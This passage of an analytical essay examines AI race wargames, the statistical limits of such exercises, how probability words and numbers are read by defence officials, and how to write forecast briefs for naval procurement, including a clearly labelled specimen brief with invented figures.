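Players choose which projects to pursue, but success depends on dice rolls. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project. Suppose, as an invented rule, that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that puts four units into a more capable system and two into making it safe has a 52 per cent chance of achieving the first each turn and a 31 per cent chance of achieving the second. If it keeps trying, the more capable system comes first 54 per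 cent of the time, safety comes first 22 per cent of the time, and both arrive in the same turn the rest of the time. Because the same choices can lead to any of these outcomes, a single game is poor evidence of whether the choices were wise.

Other events can change the order too. A team with strong cyber capabilities can steal a rival's research and catch up in one turn. A blockade of Taiwan reduces the American companies' research capacity. The facilitator can also announce that somebody outside the game has made a discovery.

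*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the top of the game's technology tree. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and they usually broke the agreements they made. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and made conflict more likely. The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between governments, and often a pause before AGI.

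Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would get ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight, so the game is weak evidence for their finding that governments react too slowly. The game also holds a US election every two turns, so it isn't surprising that elections disrupted long-term plans. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher called the party in power in Washington one of the biggest variables. But that effect also depends on how players imagine a president of the other party, and the designers found that even Americans did this poorly.

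The most striking finding, and one harder to attribute to the rules, is that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many players knew a lot about the dangers. They may have declined partly because they wanted to win and didn't have to live with the results. Real companies have shown a little more restraint, as when Anthropic put off training its next model, but delaying a training run is much easier than holding back a finished system while a rival is about to deploy one.

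The designers set the pace of AI progress faster than their own median expectations. They wanted players to take rapid change seriously, and a short timeline also kept the political world familiar. In 2019, Avin and colleagues listed the fast pace as a limitation. Five years later, they found it had been closer to reality than the pace they had expected.

The designers had underestimated AI progress, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did. They chose the pace before anyone played, so this doesn't show that playing games helps to forecast AI. The game also didn't include some important developments, such as the leading role of start-ups like OpenAI. Somebody designing an exercise today should probably run some sessions at a pace that seems too fast and others at one that seems too slow.

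### How much the results can establish

The number of sessions matters more than the number of people, because people in the same room influence one another. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants but only four groups. If half of all possible groups would ask for a certain capability, the chance that all four ask for it is 1 in 16. An analyst who tracks 30 such requests should expect all four groups to make about two of them by luck.

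Pooling games helps, but less than their number would imply, because many games repeat the same scenario. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, combines 26 games about economic disruption that cover only two scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control also combines 26 games, across five scenarios. A need that appears in several crises is more likely to be real, but the same organization designed the crises and interpreted the notes.

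The players were not a random sample either. RAND looked mainly for people who worked on AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI, and found some through recommendations. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many members worry about AI. The other 38 were for groups such as students, think tanks and AI companies, and the named categories include no government departments. The findings came from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. They had filled in their record forms for only 17 of the games.

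None of these studies had a comparison group, so the same officials might have listed the same gaps if somebody had spent two hours asking them what worried them about AI. The designers' choice of shock also affects the answers. A scenario that hides the attacker will make people ask for better attribution. The finding that identifying the attacker would have turned China from an enemy into a partner is more informative, because the choice of scenario didn't guarantee it.

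Exercises are best at finding gaps that somebody can check afterwards. A single session can raise the question of who has the legal authority to shut down a data centre, or whether there is a secure line to Beijing. Lawyers and diplomats can then find the answer, even if the session was small or the players unusual. An exercise can also show that people who have read the same briefing disagree about what to do, which a planner should know before a crisis.

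Exercises can't show how likely an event is. Rogue AI appeared in all four Robot Insurgency sessions because RAND included it in the scenario. In about a third of the later Intelligence Rising games, competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan. That share depends on the rules, the dice and what mostly Western players think China would do, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of war. It could suggest a link between chip shortages and war for forecasters to examine, but they need other evidence to estimate the probability.

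### Testing whether the order of shocks matters

Exercises could provide better evidence if organizers changed one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with better tools for attribution or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much these help. Organizers could test the effect of the order of shocks in the same way.

In Two Moonshots, participants heard about China's programme before the American company's claim to have AGI. A group that heard the claim first might see China's programme as a reaction to it, and be readier to negotiate. Organizers could test this by randomly assigning groups to one order or the other and keeping the sessions otherwise the same. They should compare the final recommendations, made when every group knows the same facts, because a difference after the first turn would show only that different news leads to different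 advice. Each participant should write down a recommendation before the discussion, and nobody should play twice.

That design tests whether the order of the news affects people's judgement. Order can also matter because early decisions are hard to reverse, and testing that requires a seminar game in which the first decision affects later turns. Suppose a navy loses access to Taiwan's chips in year 2 and learns in year 4 that a rival has automated AI research. If it responded to the chip shortage by cancelling contracts and letting its engineers go, it can't simply rehire them in year 4. If the events had come in the other order, it might have bought chips before the shortage began and kept its engineers. The facilitator should carry over money, staff and contracts from one turn to the next, and judge both orders by the same rules.

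Four sessions would be too few for either test. Suppose two groups get each order, and both groups with one order negotiate while both with the other race. If order made no difference and two of the four groups were going to negotiate anyway, a perfect split like this would still have a one in three chance of occurring. With four groups for each order, the chance of a perfect split falls to about 3 per cent. Real results would be less clear-cut. If 8 of 10 groups negotiated in one order and 3 of 10 in the other, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A convincing test would therefore probably need more than twenty sessions, which is feasible for an organization that has already run hundreds.

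## Explaining the uncertainty to defence planners

Most of the people who decide what a navy buys will never take part in an exercise. They will read a one- or two-page brief between meetings, then approve a budget line or ask for changes. A careful forecast can fail if these readers remember only one date, or take "possible" to mean whatever likelihood suits them.

### How defence ministries use forecasts

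A contingency plan sets out what forces should do if a particular crisis comes. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners may disagree about how likely each crisis is, but they prepare responses without first settling the disagreement. They can do this because writing a plan takes few resources, so a staff can write one even if half its members think the war it covers will never happen.

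The odds matter more when a ministry decides what to buy. It can't afford separate forces for every contingency it plans for, so it usually picks a few planning scenarios and buys forces that could cope with those. In 1993, for example, the US defence department planned for two large regional wars at nearly the same time, and used hypothetical attacks by Iraq and North Korea to illustrate them. The scenarios helped it decide how many divisions and ships to keep, and weren't predictions that either country would attack.

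Budgets then fix those choices for a while. The US defence department plans its spending five years ahead and revises the figures every year. If an AI forecast changes just after officials have settled the next budget, the change may have no effect for a year.

Procurement is slower still. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) use this example to argue that US defence plans rest on an outdated assumption about how fast science advances. The US developed its funded programme over decades when almost nobody foresaw broadly capable AI. Designers had to guess what scientific advances an enemy could use during a weapon's life, and they based their guesses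 on the past pace of science.

Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, is a good example of a shock that sped up progress. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory experiments by around 2020. A careful analyst in 2015 would have had little reason to expect such a jump.

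But Generous and colleagues chose cases in which AI had already succeeded, so these don't show how often such jumps happen. Predicting a protein's shape is also a computing problem, whereas somebody has to build a new submarine detector and test it at sea. Generous and colleagues conclude that the present course can't preserve security, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the plans depend on a pace of science that nobody can now take for granted.

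### What security leaders told OpenAI

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security, science and economics for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. They thank 18 people, including a former navy secretary, two former deputy national security advisers and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict how AI would affect security or that they knew the best course of action.

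Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that some people tell leaders AI will wipe out humanity, while others tell them it can't do simple addition. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On that view, officials have heard the facts about AI but don't quite believe them, and a longer brief won't help. Pruet and colleagues suggest letting officials try the technology on their own problems. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, thought AI's military effect would depend more on how well the forces absorbed it than on the technology itself.

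The paper also argues that much of the disagreement over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to the difference between two years and ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. This is true for submarines but less so for software and training, where eight extra years would make a large difference. Some forecasters also still expect to wait longer than ten years.

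To show what is at stake, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines first deployed. The whole example depends on the multiplier. If it were 2, the field would make twenty years' worth of progress in that decade, which the submarines' designers might well have allowed for.

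Their most useful idea for anyone writing a brief is "false stability". When experts disagree this much, expensive changes look premature, so ministries put them off. Things then seem calm only because nobody has acted on the possibility that the old plans no longer work.

The interviews are fairly weak evidence about what defence leaders think in general. OpenAI sells AI, one of the 18 people is its chief economist, and the paper includes no count of how many people held each view. It also doesn't independently confirm the argument from Los Alamos, since Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers.

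### Words for odds

Intelligence agencies have argued about how to express uncertainty since at least 1951. In March that year, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

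Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. It never became compulsory, partly because colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought it gave language a bogus precision. The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British "probability yardstick" use the same idea.

| Kent's table | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |
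| Probable: 63–87% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less |

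The American and British scales differ enough to cause trouble between allies. A 22 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but falls between two ranges on the British one, which leaves gaps so that analysts don't argue over a single percentage point. A British officer who writes "realistic possibility" means slightly less than an even chance, but the American scale has no matching phrase, so an American reader may assume a much lower probability.

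Kent also wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers who saw it would then know they needed a contingency plan. This rule could suit a shock that nobody has listed, but it works only if the writer uses "possible" rarely. The rule also doesn't help a planner decide how much to spend.

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a war a 50 per cent chance, but with low confidence, because the evidence is thin. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

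Low confidence in an estimate suggests that new evidence could change it a lot. That gives planners a reason to prefer contracts the navy can amend, and to review the estimate soon.

### What officials do with words and numbers

In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, the former CIA officer Richards Heuer described a small test of these phrases. Twenty-three NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and wrote down the percentage they took each phrase to mean. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on the other phrases. A survey of intelligence readers by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

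People who write a report together can misunderstand each other too. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire was holding but "could be broken within a week", meaning a chance of about 30 per cent. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought it meant about 80 per cent.

The period a probability covers matters as much as the phrase used to express it. An event with a 5 per cent chance each month may not seem worth a meeting, but its chance over a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent. Heuer's chapter gives 60 per cent, which comes from adding the twelve months together. A brief should always state the period along with the chance, and the period should match the decision being made; a year is usually the wrong period for decisions about a ship.

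Publishing an official scale doesn't solve the problem, because readers don't look it up. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of showing the American intelligence scale to 924 people. Without the scale, their readings matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time. Only printing the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised this substantially, to 66 per cent. The official ranges may also be badly chosen. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people better understood scales based on evidence of how people use the words than those adopted by American and British intelligence.

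Some officials resist numbers because they fear a percentage will make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. In one of the stories, some officials read that analysts thought it "likely" that hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Others read the same story with 65 and 80 per cent in place of those words. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

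Officials were more willing to wait when given numbers, and the study found no sign that numbers made them reckless. Among the 199 who read only the hostage story, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers, and support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52. The other 208 officials read three stories. They too became more willing to wait, but numbers had no clear effect on their overall support for action.

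Part of the reason may be that numbers are easier to combine. The raid works only if the hostages are there and the soldiers can get them out. If the chances of these are 65 and 80 per cent, the raid has a 52 per cent chance of working, which is close to a coin toss, but "likely" and "very likely" make the odds sound much better.

More caution isn't always better. If a navy asks for another study every time it is given a percentage, it may still be waiting for results when AI arrives. A brief that gives odds should therefore also explain the risks of waiting.

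Numbers were less helpful to officials who had to produce the estimates. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the group of 208 to judge the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages had error scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they were too quick to choose percentages near 0 or 100. The worst estimators accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half.

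Excessive certainty was common in a much larger study. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

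Friedman gave some participants an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes to read. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would have done better still, scoring 0.250, if they had answered 50 per cent every time.

The survey collected quick answers, whereas a formal estimate can take weeks of staff work. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts, Canadian intelligence analysts were not confident enough. A ministry therefore shouldn't automatically pull every formal estimate towards 50 per cent. It should record its own estimates and check whether they tend to be too confident or not confident enough.

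### Getting several shocks onto one page

A planner who faces several shocks has to combine their odds, and people do this badly when the odds are given in words. In the four experiments in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people averaged and multiplied probabilities more accurately when given numbers, and the result held for intelligence analysts too. If a brief calls one shock "likely" and another a "realistic possibility", few readers would work out that the baseline forecast has only about a one in five chance of holding, so the brief's author should calculate and state that figure.

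For example, in the invented model from the earlier calculation, with one accelerator and one decelerator, AI has a 47 per cent chance of arriving early, a 22 per cent chance of arriving on the baseline date, and a 31 per cent chance of arriving late.

Those figures leave no room for a shock that nobody has listed. Suppose the staff set aside 20 per cent for futures in which an unlisted shock changes the date. The listed futures then share the other 80 per cent, so each of their chances shrinks by a fifth, to 37, 18 and 25 per cent. Rounded to the nearest five, the chances on the page are 35 per cent for early, 20 for the baseline date, 25 for late and 20 for an unlisted shock. The figure for an unlisted shock is a judgement, and the staff should say so in the brief.

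The brief also needs a decision, such as whether to buy the contract clause from the earlier example, which lets the navy order the shipyard to finish upgrading its ships' computers within a year. Without the clause, the chance of failure was about 34 per cent. If the navy takes six months to notice that the accelerator has arrived, the clause comes too late to prevent some failures, but it still lowers the chance of failure by about 29 percentage points. With a fifth of the probability set aside for unlisted shocks, the chance of failure without the clause is at least 27 per cent, and the clause lowers it by at least 23 points.

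The next part is a specimen. Every number in it is invented, and a real brief would name real years.

### A specimen brief: should the navy buy the early-completion clause?

The staff recommend buying the clause this month for 10. Under the present contract, there is at least a 25 per cent chance that AI will reach the threshold before the shipyard finishes the upgrade in year 5, which would cost the navy about 100. The clause would reduce that chance by at least 20 percentage points, and a reduction of 10 points would be enough to justify its price. The shipyard's offer ends this month, and the staff don't expect better evidence before then.

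If current trends continue without a shock, AI will reach the threshold in year 6. The staff think this baseline forecast will probably be wrong.

| When AI reaches the threshold | Chance |
|---|---|
| Before year 6, because of a listed shock | 35% |
| In year 6, as in the baseline | 20% |
| After year 6, because of a listed shock | 25% |
| Earlier or later, because of a shock nobody has listed | 20% |

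| Shock | Chance that it comes within 6 years | Effect if it comes alone in year 2 | Warning | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | 60% | AI arrives in year 4 | None beforehand; about six months to recognize it | Early-completion clause |
| Lasting loss of advanced chips | 45% | AI arrives in year 10 | Perhaps weeks; chip deliveries confirm it within two months | Size of the chip reserve |
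| Unlisted shock | 20% set aside | Unknown | Possibly none | Spare power, space and money in the ship programme |

The order of events could change AI's arrival date by three years. If AI takes over AI research in year 2 and the chips are lost in year 4, AI arrives in year 4. If the chips are lost in year 2 and AI takes over AI research in year 4, AI arrives in year 7.

The staff have low confidence in these estimates because there are no comparable past events from which to measure the rates. If automated research is only half as likely each year as estimated, the clause is still worth buying, though only just. But if automated research made progress four times as fast instead of twice as fast, the clause would almost always come too late, and the navy would have to start some of the work now.

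The staff will review these estimates in six months, or at once if outside evaluators report that the pace of AI progress has doubled.

### Two worse briefs

A one-date brief on the same question might read: "AI will reach the threshold in year 6. The upgrade finishes in year 5, so no change is needed." This advice depends entirely on a date that has about a four in five chance of being wrong. The brief is short, clear and easy to approve, and a board that approved it would save 10 without learning that it had accepted at least a one in four chance of losing 100.

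A vague brief might read: "AI could progress faster or slower than expected, and the navy should monitor developments closely." Nobody could prove this wrong, but it wouldn't help the board decide anything. The board would probably do nothing, and could later say it had considered the risk.

### How honest briefs go wrong

Readers could still mistake the specimen's percentages for measurements, although they come from guessed rates. Rounding helps a little, but too much of it throws away information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and found that they became less accurate when rounded to match standard probability phrases. Most of those forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead, so the result is a weak reason to give precise percentages for AI shocks six years away. Rounding those to the nearest five or ten percentage points seems about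 right.

Vagueness can lead to action as well as inaction. The same study describes the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their written report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report had meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Vague wording lets readers keep the view they started with. With AI, many officials start with a programme they have already paid for, so they will usually treat vague wording as an excuse to wait.

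A frightening future can also draw attention away from likelier ones, because a detailed scenario seems more probable than it is. Asking about only one outcome also makes it seem more probable. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others about the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110.

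Friedman thinks this habit may have contributed to the mistake over Iraq in 2002, when American analysts focused on whether imported aluminium tubes were for making nuclear material. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. The remedy is to ask about all the main possibilities together. For example, the staff could ask experts to divide 100 points among four outcomes, rather than only asking how likely a rival is to automate AI research by 2030: the rival does it first, their own country does it first, both do it at about the same time, or nobody does it by then.

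The most dangerous kind of brief could help to start an arms race. Fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead can tempt a country to attack first. Pruet and colleagues point out that a country has little reason to do this if AI's military benefits grow gradually, because it would lose more from a war than from waiting. But leaders act on what they believe about these incentives, and those beliefs come partly from briefs. A staff that writes "whoever gets there first wins" therefore makes war more likely if the claim is false, and possibly even if it is true.

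Some defensive advice carries a similar risk. Generous and colleagues suggest that the United States prepare a wide variety of weapons, so that no single AI-assisted breakthrough could disarm it. They acknowledge that this could lead to a destabilizing arms race. A rival that saw the new weapons might not believe they were only for retaliation.

Leaving the danger out of the brief would be dishonest, but the brief can separate claims that people tend to treat as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 40 per cent chance of being first to automate AI research and, if it is first, a 25 per cent chance of gaining a decisive military advantage. The chance of both is 10 per cent. That is still worth preparing for, but a brief that mentioned only the 40 per cent would make the danger seem much greater. The brief can also give priority to responses that protect the country without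 threatening anyone, such as securing networks and keeping backup systems that work without AI.

### Linking forecasts to choices

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell from that figure whether a given policy would change it to 10 or 30. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. They expect that senior officials will have to direct this work, because it rarely happens otherwise.

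This is good advice for a president or a finance minister, who may be able to change the odds. A navy mostly can't, because nothing it buys will affect whether a company automates AI research. It needs to know how its choices affect its losses, which is why the specimen gives the chance of failure with and without the clause. A ministry that asks only how to change the odds may overlook cheap ways to limit its losses.

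### Whether officials need a single assumption

Many officials would object that a ministry can't plan from a table of probabilities. A defence programme involves hundreds of offices, and if the shipyard plans for AI in year 4 while the training school plans for year 8, the ships will arrive before there are crews who can use them. A parliament votes for one sum of money, and a contract needs one delivery date. Given several possible futures, each office may also protect its budget by planning for the one that favours its own projects. A single planning assumption prevents this and makes it clear who was wrong.

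This argument is serious, and it holds even when the forecast is good. But a single assumption can outlive the reasons for it. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan their spending on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. That forecast was right, since the next great war began twenty years later. In 1928, however, the government made the rule renew automatically, so the ten years were always counted from the present. By the time the government dropped the rule in 1932, Britain had lost much of its capacity to build weapons, and it then had to rearm in a hurry.

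Friedman argues that intelligence agencies should avoid "single-outcome forecasting", in which analysts assess one hypothesis instead of assigning probabilities to several. This advice is about analysis and doesn't rule out using a single assumption for budgeting. A ministry can first estimate the whole range of possible dates and then choose one for everyone to use.

The date it chooses shouldn't automatically be the most likely one or the median. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs the navy $c_e$, and each year of being ready too late costs $c_l$. Moving the planned date slightly later saves money if AI hasn't arrived by then, and costs money if it has. The two effects balance at the date by which the chance that AI has arrived is

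$$\frac{c_e}{c_e + c_l}$$

If being late is as bad as being early, the navy should plan for the date by which AI has a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, which is year 6 in the invented model without the reserve for unlisted shocks. If being late is three times as bad, it should plan for the date with a 25 per cent chance, after about 4.4 years. If being late is nine times as bad, it should use the date with a 10 per cent chance, after 3.5 years. The forecast is the same in all three cases, so an official who asks for one date is also asking somebody to decide how much worse it is to be late than early. The minister should decide that, rather than the forecaster.

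A single assumption about timing is much safer if the ministry publishes it with the odds that it is wrong, gives it an expiry date, and lists the projects that would fail if it were. Every office can then plan for the same year, while a small part of the budget pays for preparations for other years. The ministry should renew the assumption only by a fresh decision, based on an updated brief.
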